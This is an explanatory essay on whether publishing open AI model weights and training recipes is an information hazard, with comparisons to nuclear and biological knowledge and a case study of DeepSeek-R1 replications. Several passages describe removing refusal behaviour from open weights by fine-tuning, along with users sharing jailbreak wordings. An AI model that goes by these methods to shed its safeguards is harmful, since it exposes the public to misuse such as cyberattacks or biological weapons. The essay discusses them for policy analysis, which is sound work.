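# Whether publishing AI model weights and training recipes is an information hazard, and how the case compares with controls on other dual-use knowledge

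## What are model weights, training recipes and information hazards?

An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) lists about thirty kinds, with examples ranging from hydrogen bomb blueprints to film reviews that give away the ending. Several companies now let anyone download the weights, or working core, of capable AI models, and some also publish the methods they used to build them. People disagree about whether these releases belong in the same class as the bomb blueprint, and about what to do if they do. Biologists, nuclear physicists and cryptographers argued about publication in their own fields long before, so the AI case can be compared with theirs.

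### What training produces

A language model takes in text and calculates a text response using numbers called weights, also known as parameters. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) explained in a 2024 report on open models that the weights determine the model's output for a given input, and that training on numerous examples sets their values.

The weights start as random numbers. The developer's software repeatedly takes a stretch of text split into tokens (words or fragments of words), computes a guess at the next token, compares the guess with the actual token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of tokens, the guesses are good enough that the model can continue a proof or repair a program. Developers call this stage pretraining. In a shorter stage, post-training, they adjust the same weights again by rewarding good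 answers, so that the model works through problems in steps, uses tools such as a web browser and refuses some harmful requests.

Training produces a file of numbers, which is useful only when a computer loads it and runs the calculation. The file contains no readable sentences, and nobody can open it and see how the model repairs a program.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models, the larger of which has 116.8 billion weights. OpenAI stored most of them at 4.25 bits each, a form of compression called quantization, so the file is 60.8 gibibytes and the model fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, such as NVIDIA's H100. The smaller model runs on machines with 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have. Training the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours on H100s, or about 240 years on a single chip.

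Larger models need more powerful hardware. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model whose weights were released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to its model card. At about four bits each, they take up roughly 1.5 terabytes, which fits on an external drive, but no ordinary computer can run the model. It uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which only 104 billion of the weights help compute any one token. The selection changes from token to token, though, so in normal use all the weights have to be held in fast memory. The hardware named in the card's listing is a Dell server built on NVIDIA's B300 chips. A mid-sized firm or a university could probably buy or rent one, but a hobbyist would struggle to.

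Anyone who holds the weights can also train them further, which is called fine-tuning. It uses the same error-correcting procedure as the original training, but starts from finished weights instead of random ones and runs on a much smaller set of new examples. Someone might fine-tune a model on a language that its developer neglected, or on a hospital's own records. NTIA observed that such customization usually takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a new model, and expected the gap to widen. Some changes, such as merging two models into one, need no new data.

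Fine-tuning works just as well for harmful purposes. Models are trained to refuse harmful requests, and because this behavior is stored in the weights, further training can remove it. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested this risk by fine-tuning private copies of the larger model in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might. It concluded that even these copies fell short of the threshold for high-risk capability under its own rules.

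### Four things a developer can release

The most guarded option is to release no files and sell access to the model as a service. Users type into a web page, or their software sends requests through an API (application programming interface, the channel by which one program calls another). The model runs on machines that the developer controls, and users receive only its answers. The developer can keep logs, filter inputs and outputs, and cut off a customer. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their strongest models this way. This control is imperfect because users share wordings that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse, and some companies also sell fine-tuning through the API.

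Publishing a model's weights makes it an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can run, alter and pass on without the developer seeing what they do with it. A developer can also offer the same model as a service. Amazon offers Ergo, launched on 1 December 2026, both as a service on its own cloud and as a download, as Harsh Shivam reported in *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* (2026). When the French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4, it warned that the safeguards running on its API would not automatically come with the download, and that teams hosting the model themselves would have to build their own, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). A licence can set conditions on how a downloaded model is used. Amazon's permits modification and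 commercial use subject to an acceptable-use policy, but NTIA noted that restrictions of this sort can be hard to enforce.

Weights reveal little about the training recipe, which is the choice of data, the algorithms, the settings and the code used to make them. A developer can publish a recipe with or without the weights, and developers often publish only part of it. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss describes the model's internal layout in detail but the training text in only a few phrases (trillions of tokens, with an emphasis on science, coding and general knowledge). Moonshot AI published the architecture of Kimi K3, and estimates that the new design improved scaling efficiency, roughly what a developer gets for its computing power, about 2.5 times over the previous Kimi model. But NVIDIA, which carries the model in its own catalogue, lists the size of the training data and how Moonshot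 AI collected and labelled it as "undisclosed". AI World's *The new engines of Open Source AI* (2026), an analysis with NVIDIA funding, also distinguishes releases that include the recipe with the weights from those that don't.

Recipes and weights are useful to different people. A better architecture is very useful to a company with thousands of chips and a team of engineers, but almost useless to someone who wants a working model right away, who would get much more from the weights. Weights are therefore the main concern when the feared misuse is by lone criminals, but recipes matter at least as much when the concern is rival laboratories or states.

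The fullest release includes the weights, code, documentation and training data. Academic researchers have the strongest interest in this kind of release. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that tracing a model's biases to their source requires the training data as well as the model. They named BLOOM and Pythia as projects that made a point of sharing such materials, but added that most open models come without them. Little had changed by 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which supplied the information about data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source, asks for. In his introduction to the report, Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, does mention a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training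 code together. Calling a downloadable model "open source" is therefore usually wrong, and "open-weight" is the safer term.

A developer can also choose an arrangement in between, such as giving weights only to vetted researchers, or releasing a model in stages and watching for trouble before widening access. Policy writers call these restricted arrangements managed access, a term that also covers services the provider controls.

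### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the dissemination, or potential dissemination, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes lies and mistakes, such as the claim that a carcinogenic drug is safe. It covers secrets that might leak as well as those that already have, and it requires only a risk of harm. Bostrom also excludes harm that words cause by being an act, such as a dictator's order to invade. Whether information is a hazard also depends on whose interests are considered. A tip to the police about a burglar's whereabouts is an information hazard for the burglar but benefits nearly everyone else.

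He then sorts hazards by the form in which information passes between people. A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without a detailed specification. For example, a well-prepared physicist may need no guidance beyond the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, and merely demonstrating that such a bomb works makes others more likely to try and succeed.

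An *attention hazard* can arise from information that is already public. An adversary has to search among countless ways of doing harm for a good one. If officials talk constantly about the danger of viral weapons, they shorten that search, even if every fact they mention was already published. Bostrom concludes that the better defenders become at discussing their worst weaknesses, the more useful their discussions may be to an attacker.

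Much of this information is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Biology is the standard example. People use it to fight disease and malnourishment, but Bostrom worried that it might also let them build weapons of mass destruction. Someone building a biological weapon would draw on virology, genetics and ordinary medicine, all of which people study for good reasons, so there is no separate body of dangerous biology to restrict.

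AI models are also dual-use, and the US government adopted the term "dual-use foundation models" for the most capable general-purpose ones. Harmful and beneficial uses are hard to separate in security work, where defenders need to find, reproduce and safely repair software flaws, and attackers need the first two of those skills. Mistral advertises a score of 51% for Large 4 on an index of how well a model can do all three.

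### Why the question arises now

Publishing a weak model raises few of these worries, but the leading open-weight models are no longer weak. Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model in the world when Moonshot AI released its weights, according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*. By Moonshot AI's own figures, the model scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, against 88.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored well below Fable 5 on a broad exam of expert knowledge taken without tools, at 43.5 against 53.3. A company's tests of its own product deserve some suspicion, but independent comparisons also find a short gap. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that several flagship open-weight models matched, on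 the day of their release, a score that a closed model had first reached roughly two to six months before.

If that pattern continues, an ability now available only through a company's logged and filtered service could be publicly downloadable within six months. According to Krikorian, policymakers in Washington debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. American companies were still arguing about open weights when Ergo appeared in December. The Khaleej Times reported in *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026) that supporters expected open weights to bring better access and more competition, while critics cited safety.

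### Three questions that people run together

It takes three separate judgements to get from "it is an information hazard" to "nobody should publish it", though participants in this debate often treat the two claims as equivalent.

Bostrom defined information hazards broadly. He was willing to count medical and agricultural advances that reduce infant mortality, because a larger population might bring problems of its own, though he noted that such a risk does not make a development bad on balance. A great deal of valuable knowledge would meet his definition, so classifying a release as an information hazard does very little to settle whether it is harmful on balance.

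*Is the release harmful on balance?* Answering this requires evidence about what people do with the model, what they could have done without it, and what they gain from it. This evidence tends to come late, so anyone who decides before release has to rely on a forecast. NTIA pointed out that most research on what these models can do uses models that are already public, so proof that a model is dangerous enough to withhold might arrive only after its release.

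*Should anyone restrict it?* Even a harmful release may not be worth restricting if the same ability is available elsewhere, or if the restriction would do more harm than the release. Bostrom wrote that in many cases "the best response is no response", because the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms and ignorance has its own dangers. He warned that secrecy has historically served special interests, and that clumsy attempts to suppress information draw attention to it. His example was *Spycatcher*, a memoir he found rather dull, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. But a release that does more good than harm might still justify a short delay while defenders prepare. The answer also depends on who would impose the restriction. A company can keep its own weights private for any reason, including a commercial one, but a government that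 wants to stop everybody from publishing has to show that a ban would work and that it has the legal power to impose one.

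## Do weights and recipes fit the definition?

Bostrom wrote his definition with facts, ideas and designs in mind, and a weights file isn't obviously any of these. The definition sets conditions about truth, spread and harm. Publication clearly meets the condition about spread. Unpublished weights on a closed developer's servers meet it too, because a thief might copy them. It is harder to judge whether weights and recipes meet the condition about truth.

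### Must the information be true?

Unlike a sentence such as "this drug is safe", a number in a language model's weights is neither true nor false. If only statements can be true, weights fall outside the definition.

But Bostrom's own examples of a data hazard are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon, which don't state anything either. They can still be accurate. A sequence is accurate if its letters match the virus's genome and a virus built from them works, and a blueprint is accurate if a bomb built from it would go off. Bostrom said that he was assuming a broad common-sense notion of truth, and he put the word "true" in brackets, so this kind of accuracy is presumably enough. Weights can be accurate in the same way, because the published file either matches the numbers that training produced or is corrupt and makes the model output gibberish.

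Weights can meet the truth condition even if the model makes mistakes or helps people lie. If a criminal uses a downloaded model to write fraudulent emails, the emails are false, but the developer released only the weights. Similarly, an accurate manual for forging banknotes is an information hazard even though the notes made with it are fake. Bad medical advice from a model is harder to classify, because the harm comes from someone believing a falsehood, and Bostrom set such cases aside.

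### Must anyone understand it?

An engineer studies a bomb blueprint and then knows how to build the bomb. Nobody can learn chemistry by reading a weights file.

Bostrom's definition doesn't require anyone to understand the information, only that it may "enable some agent to cause harm". Genomes are again a useful comparison, since hardly anyone can look at a genetic sequence and see why the virus kills. Bostrom noted that the genomes of Ebola, Marburg, smallpox and the 1918 flu were already public, and he worried because DNA synthesis machines were improving and becoming easier to get. These machines can make DNA from a sequence even if the operator can't read it. Weights need a computer, which is far more common than a synthesizer, although the largest models need very expensive computers. A model also answers in ordinary language as soon as it loads, whereas someone with a strand of viral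 DNA still has skilled laboratory work to do. A person who asks the model about viruses would also have to do that work before anyone came to harm.

### Tool or knowledge?

One could still object that weights are a tool, not knowledge. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper that the user takes home if the model is open-weight, but can deal with only under a company's control if it is closed.

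On this view, a person who downloads a model has acquired a machine but no new knowledge. Lathes and calculators also let people do things they couldn't do alone, and nobody calls a lathe an information hazard, though its design might be one. It shouldn't matter that the model comes as a file, because all software does. If every file that might help a criminal counts, then a drug gang's accounting spreadsheet counts too, and the term no longer describes anything specific to knowledge.

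Bostrom's paper gives this objection some support. He had a separate heading for the misuse of an information system that works as intended, such as a government database that a later regime turns against its citizens. He also thought the danger from an AI program's own ingenuity fits his scheme mainly because the program, like any dangerous technology, can be a product of research. But the misuse heading is still on his list of information hazards, and the program he had in mind was a superintelligence acting for itself rather than a file that a criminal downloads.

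The reply to this objection is that a file people can query conveys knowledge on demand. An encyclopedia contains a good deal of chemistry even if its owner has never opened it, and she can look up any of it. A model's owner can do much the same and can also ask follow-up questions.

Experimental evidence supports taking this literally. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an explainer for people who work in policy, describes a study called *Deep Ignorance*, whose team trained models of 6.9 billion weights on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats. These models scored close to chance on questions about such threats but kept their general abilities. Even after further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, they did much worse on those questions than models trained on unfiltered text. If removing the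 text removes the answers, an ordinary weights file must hold something that came from the text. Training a model to refuse requests doesn't remove it, so people who strip out the refusals get answers.

Another finding from the same study supports the other side. When a user supplied the missing information with the question, for instance through a search tool, the filtered models could still use it. So a model has an ability to work with information in addition to the information it retains from training, and this ability looks much more like a tool.

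Both descriptions seem right, for different uses. Someone who asks a model how to culture a bacterium gets knowledge, while someone who tells it to break into a company's network gets a result and may never learn how the model did it. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* lists hacking, harassment, child pornography and terrorism as possible crimes with open weights, but the danger it describes consists of advice only in the case of terrorism. Bostrom's definition covers enabling people as well as informing them, so weights meet it either way.

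The tool objection is stronger against comparisons between weights and documents. A printed genome doesn't change, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, warns that people may improve a model after its release well beyond what its developer saw in testing. However, a large model needs chips to run, and governments can try to control those. They have no equivalent control over knowledge already in somebody's head.

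### Classifying each release

If weights are a hazard at all, they are a data hazard, because the danger lies in the exact numbers. A description of them is no more use than the knowledge that smallpox has a genome. Weights are unusual among data hazards because their developer has to discover by testing what abilities training produced, and will probably miss some, whereas a virologist can say in advance roughly what makes a smallpox genome dangerous.

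The code, settings and exact mixture of text in a training recipe are specific data, but some of the most useful parts are ideas that fit in a sentence, such as the mixture-of-experts idea behind Kimi K3. Bostrom's well-prepared physicist needed only an idea, and in AI being prepared mostly means having chips. Astral Codex Ten says that when OpenAI planned in 2016 to be open, critics objected partly because they expected AI to take the form of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone who obtained one could be a leading laboratory. They didn't yet know how much computing power would matter. Today anyone with published weights can use and fine-tune a model, but can't train a better one from scratch without a great many chips. The ideas in a recipe are a hazard mainly when they reach rivals that have many chips.

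Some of what makes a laboratory good at training never gets written down. Bostrom called the risks of copying an example *template hazards*, and the example can be a firm's processes or organization. A laboratory can lose this kind of advantage when its staff leave for a competitor, even if it publishes nothing.

Announcing that a capability exists is an idea hazard even without numbers or a method, as was demonstrating that a fission bomb works. A company that keeps its weights and recipes private can hardly avoid this hazard, because it has to tell customers what its product does. News of misuse can also be an attention hazard. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that someone had used its model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and CBS News reported on the disclosure in October. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen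 its safeguards. But anyone planning such an attack could conclude from the news that a chatbot is worth trying.

Closed models also reveal information through their answers. A competitor can collect the answers and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. Bostrom called a firm's risk of losing valuable knowledge to a rival an *intellectual property hazard*, though it isn't necessarily a hazard for anyone else.

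### Development hazards

Bostrom also described a *development hazard*, which arises when progress in a field of knowledge gives people new technical, organizational or economic capabilities that have bad consequences. He put AI in this category. He also discussed the physicists who studied quantum theory and particles in the decades before the Second World War. Most of them weren't trying to build a weapon, but the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb, depended on their findings. Bostrom thought their naivety was perhaps excusable, but that scientists who can learn from their example would have much less of an excuse.

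Published training methods are more like early nuclear physics than a bomb blueprint. One paper makes training a little cheaper, another improves the way a model plans, and the capability that worries people comes from combining many such papers. Something similar can happen with weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a large one, even if each release looks acceptable on its own.

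Bostrom distinguished a development hazard from an *enemy hazard*, in which information strengthens a particular opponent. In AI, publication matters much more to the first fear than to the second. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described his own fears in a July 2026 statement on the company's website. The statement also denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open weights, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). His main concern was that an authoritarian government might build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression. He thought open weights were irrelevant to this danger, since the most dangerous model might be trained in secret for the Chinese army. His secondary concern was the misuse of powerful models for cyberattacks and biological attacks,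 together with models that don't reliably do what people intend. He thought open weights potentially carried a higher risk here, because nobody can withdraw them and it is very hard to apply guardrails or monitor use. The misuse he described is a development hazard in Bostrom's sense, because a wide range of people could abuse the technology.

The category is so broad that anyone who restricted publication on this ground would have no obvious place to stop. Bostrom noted that AI researchers may benefit from neuroscience, cognitive science, probability theory and semiconductor physics, and that general economic growth advances all of these fields.

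### Nuclear weapons and mathematics

In public, people have mostly argued about open weights by comparing them to nuclear weapons. In March 2024, the investor Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, asked fellow investor Marc Andreessen whether he would open-source the Manhattan Project (Confino, 2024, *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*). The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton compared open-sourcing big models to being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an electronics chain (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says*). The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig used the comparison to attack the claim that openness will make AI safer, as it did with software. He said in Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights* that nobody had tried to prevent nuclear annihilation through openness.

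Khosla's question about the Manhattan Project suits a training recipe better than a weights file, because the project consisted of scientists, methods and designs. Hinton's comparison to buying a working weapon in a shop is closer to downloading weights.

The analogy requires only that a few people with a model could kill a great many others and that wide ownership would offer little protection, even if the model is less destructive than a warhead. *Open source LLMs may prove Bostrom's vulnerable world* connects open models with Bostrom's thought experiment about "easier nukes", which anyone could make at home from a battery and two pieces of glass. Bostrom thought that civilization would not survive this by default, because some people would use them. Amodei has a less fanciful worry, that a capable enough model could help someone weaponize a pandemic-level virus quickly and with widely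 available materials, while a defence would take years even if everything went well, as with the American programme to develop Covid vaccines. *Superintelligence Strategy* accepts that publishing weights has clear benefits but calls it irresponsible to publish the weights of a model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction.

Andreessen answered Khosla by following the analogy with the bomb to its conclusion. Fortune (2024) reported that he called American AI laboratories the "security equivalent of Swiss cheese" and wrote that the government must therefore nationalize OpenAI immediately. According to Business Insider, his point was that if AI really needed guarding like a weapon, nobody should leave the job to a few people in San Francisco. This is a good argument against anyone who compares AI to the bomb but wants private companies to carry on as before. It doesn't show that the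 comparison is false, though. Someone could agree that the laboratories guard their secrets badly and still think publishing them would be worse.

Other critics object to how the comparison is used. Jeffries, in *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, treats it as a pretext for a self-appointed elite to keep powerful models away from "mere peasants". Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter of 24 July 2026, makes a calmer case. It concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argues that a handful of closed models would create single points of failure, and that defenders need models comparable to their attackers'. Andreessen's firm was among the original signatories, and Microsoft later counted more than 270. Many of them have a commercial interest in open models, as Anthropic does in closed models and Khosla did in OpenAI.

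Then there is the complaint that restricting weights would amount to a ban on mathematics. Put like that, it isn't very convincing. A weights file is a list of numbers, but a smallpox genome is a list of letters, and a list of either can help someone do harm. (Whether the law should treat such a list as speech is a separate question.)

A better version of the complaint is that models are dual-use, and that a dangerous model and a harmless one perform the same kinds of arithmetic. As with biology, there is no separate dangerous part to prohibit, so an effective ban might have to restrict ordinary research and ordinary computers. A nuclear weapon, by contrast, has far fewer peaceful uses and needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which inspectors can look for. This is a serious argument about whether a restriction would work and what harm it would do, but someone who is sure that weights are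 an information hazard could accept all of it.

The analogy with nuclear weapons overstates the danger in one way and understates it in another, since a bomb does far more damage than anyone has yet done with an open-weight model, but a file is far easier to copy than a bomb. Some people who use the analogy also limit it. In an October 2024 Semafor interview, *Vinod Khosla on OpenAI, national security and AI’s climate impact*, Khosla said he would forbid open-sourcing only for state-of-the-art models. Lessig thought the models available when he made the comparison were unlikely to pose a significant risk. Nuclear technology also has civilian uses. DT Next's *Risk and reward*, a column on the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026, suggested that the United States was treating its best models like nuclear weapons while China treated its own like nuclear energy, which a country can export to win friends.

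### Size and likelihood

Weights, recipes and announcements can all meet Bostrom's definition, but only if they pose some risk of harm. A post written for the research group Convergence Analysis recommends the weaker phrase "potential information hazard" where nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, and advises against applying the label to all biological research. By this standard, a model that can find and exploit software flaws is an actual information hazard, while a small model that translates menus is at most a potential one.

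That still leaves a very wide range of releases under one label, and the case for restricting any of them depends on how much harm it would do and how likely that harm is. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that releasing the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause around 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only well-safeguarded closed models had these abilities. Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like Covid, which by the essay's count killed about 30 million people. One extra pandemic of that size every 300 years would average 100,000 deaths a year. The essay weighs these deaths against two benefits of open weights, which are that they help AI safety research and make the public more aware of AI. Both could reduce larger risks.

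The figure of 100,000 is one writer's guess. If the true figure were ten, the release would still be an information hazard, but hardly anyone would want to ban it.

The concept can also support openness. Bostrom thought that perhaps the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to free inquiry was an information hazard. Norms of truth-seeking are fragile, and people who allow convenient exceptions to them may end up losing them. A government that has learned to suppress dangerous releases might also suppress embarrassing ones.

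Many participants say they want evidence to decide the matter. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for a rigorous cost-benefit analysis in place of an ideological commitment to openness, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. The participants disagree mainly about what should happen while the evidence is missing. Amodei wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The signatories of the Nvidia letter also favour rigorous evaluation, but they warn against premature restrictions and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Governments would then wait for harm before restricting anything, and by that time the weights may already be on thousands of computers.

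## What can others do with a published training recipe?

Weights are ready to use, but a laboratory that follows a training recipe also needs chips, data and engineers who know how to run a large training job. Published recipes also tend to leave out failed experiments, so anyone following one may repeat some of them.

The clearest evidence of how much a recipe helps others comes from reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. OpenAI announced one in September 2024 without explaining how the model was built. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model's weights and method in January 2025, and by May many other groups had tried to copy its work.

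### From o1 to R1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced the model o1 mainly through its test scores. On the 2024 AIME, a competition exam for top US high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI credited large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and reported that scores kept rising with more of this training and with more computing time for each question. OpenAI did not disclose the algorithm, data or model size, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning.

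Competitors therefore learned that the approach worked, roughly what kind of training it involved, and that more computing power helped. These things are useful to know before committing hundreds of chips to an experiment. If this was a hazard at all, it was what Bostrom calls an idea hazard.

DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives much more. DeepSeek started from its own base model, V3, which has 671 billion weights and had already been pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. In an experiment called R1-Zero, the model made sixteen attempts at each question, and a program could check the answers. The program compared a mathematical answer with the known one, or ran the model's code against tests, and rewarded correct results. It also rewarded laying the answer out properly, but not the quality of the reasoning.

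The algorithm, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same question. It gives each attempt a score called an advantage:

*advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards*

Suppose four of the sixteen attempts are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0 (leaving aside the reward for layout). The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The software then adjusts the weights to make the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, limiting how much each step can change the model. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second model of similar size to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO doesn't use one, which saves a good deal of memory and computation.

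If all sixteen attempts are wrong, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a base model that already gets hard questions right some of the time.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its own work, but the answers were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To make the finished model, R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on a few thousand examples of readable working, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on about 800,000 examples, and applied another round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the same test, against 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1.

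DeepSeek put the cost at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. This came on top of roughly $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. It also excludes DeepSeek's trial runs on a smaller model with different chips. The $294,000 is therefore closer to the cost of following the recipe with an existing base model than to the cost of inventing the recipe.

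### What the copies achieved

DeepSeek kept its training data private. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to replicate R1, reports that DeepSeek also left out many of its settings at first. Some groups used distillation, fine-tuning a smaller model on R1's written solutions to public problems. Others repeated the reinforcement learning on public problems. The scores below come from the survey and DeepSeek's paper. All of these models started from Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

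| Model | Weights | Further training | 2024 AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-R1 | 32 billion | about 79,000 examples from R1 | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek's distilled model | 32 billion | about 800,000 examples from R1 | 72.6% |
| OpenThoughts | 32 billion | 114,000 examples from R1 | 68.0% |
| S1k-1.1 | 32 billion | 1,000 examples from R1 | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek's Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | 32 billion | reinforcement learning only | 47.0% |
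| DeepSeek's distilled model | 7 billion | about 800,000 examples from R1 | 55.5% |
| Open-R1 | 7 billion | examples from R1, mathematics only | 36.7% |

Outsiders without DeepSeek's private data matched its distilled model at 32 billion weights but fell well short at 7 billion, even though Open-R1, the smaller attempt, also started from a Qwen model specialized in mathematics, as DeepSeek did. The private data may have mattered more for the smaller model.

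The copies were probably worse than these scores suggest. Zhang and colleagues found that only two of the projects clearly described removing exam questions from their training data, and that questions from another popular mathematics test had leaked into several of the public datasets. On the newer 2025 AIME, OpenThoughts' larger model dropped from 68.0% to 49.3% and Light-R1 from 73.0% to 64.3%, while R1 dropped only from 79.8% to about 75%. Most projects also trained on little besides mathematics and code, so they copied R1's skill at competition problems rather than the whole model.

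The groups that repeated the reinforcement learning often worked on a very small scale. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes TinyZero, a low-cost project from the University of California, Berkeley, and DeepScaleR, which trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 40,000 mathematics problems. DeepScaleR started from a model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1, so it didn't test the recipe alone. The largest models in the survey's comparison of these projects had 32 billion weights, about a twentieth of R1's size. These projects don't show whether the published method would be enough for an outsider to rebuild R1.

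### Idea, recipe or weights?

It's hard to tell how much OpenAI's announcement helped DeepSeek. Four months is a short time, but DeepSeek already had a strong base model, an algorithm and 512 suitable chips, and it may have been working on reasoning before o1 appeared.

Some of o1's ability may also have reached DeepSeek through text. DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages it used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 might have learned from them indirectly, but it denied adding such material on purpose in the last phase of pretraining. To check that the method worked without this help, DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-weight Qwen model released in August 2024, a month before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, against 7.9% for the ordinary version. So the method can teach some reasoning to a model that wasn't trained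 on o1's, though this test gives little evidence of how much V3 owed to OpenAI.

For a small group, R1's answers were more useful than its recipe. DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight model distilled from those answers scored 72.6%, while a similar model scored 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. A model trained on the thousand S1k-1.1 examples also scored above 47.0%, although it started from a stronger version of Qwen. DeepSeek concluded that small models trained by reinforcement learning alone need enormous computing power and may still not match distilled ones.

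A laboratory that wants to build the best model in the world, however, has no better model to learn from. DeepSeek thought that further progress might still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, and a good recipe is very useful for that work.

Published weights also helped, because nearly all the replications began from somebody else's open-weight model, usually Qwen, so the expensive part of the work was already done. The starting model's quality seems to matter as much as its size. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on its own models of 7 billion and 16 billion weights failed because the models repeated themselves and couldn't make use of longer reasoning, but other groups had some success with Qwen models of 3 billion and 7 billion. A recipe for the last stage of training is therefore much more useful when good open weights are available, and a developer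 who assesses the release of weights and recipes separately will underestimate how much each helps others.

### Unwritten skill and failed attempts

Much of what a training team knows is about what goes wrong. DeepSeek found that a setting that limits how much each training step can change the model hurt performance when it was too low and made training unstable when it was too high. When DeepSeek rewarded R1 for answers that a second model graded as helpful, R1's grades rose while its programming got worse, so DeepSeek used that reward only in the last 400 training steps. It also tried rewarding each step of a model's reasoning, but gave up partly because it is hard to define a step or tell whether one is correct.

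An outsider could lose months on any of these problems. DeepSeek helped other developers by describing them, but most laboratories have little reason to do the same, and a written warning can't replace an engineer who has seen a training run fail. DeepSeek's paper credits different people with the mathematics tasks, the code tasks, the data, the computing systems and the monitoring of the final run, so a rival would probably have to hire several of them to get the knowledge that isn't in the paper.

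This barrier weakens over time because teams that replicate a recipe write down previously unwritten know-how, which later teams can start from. Zhang and colleagues gathered typical learning rates and batch sizes from the replications that reported them, at a time when DeepSeek hadn't published its own for the distilled models. The Open-R1 team, at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, found that training a model on 94,000 of its problems worked better than training on the full set of 220,000, probably because the rest were easier.

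### How quickly does a method get cheaper?

A method that needs a large cluster today may need only a small one in a few years, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less computation. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months.

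That range is wide. Suppose that a base model costs $6 million today and that only the algorithms improve. After four years, an equally good model would cost about $94,000 if the requirement halves every eight months, under $8,000 if it halves every five, and about $560,000 if it halves every fourteen. A hobbyist could afford the lowest figure, but only a company or a well-funded laboratory could afford the highest.

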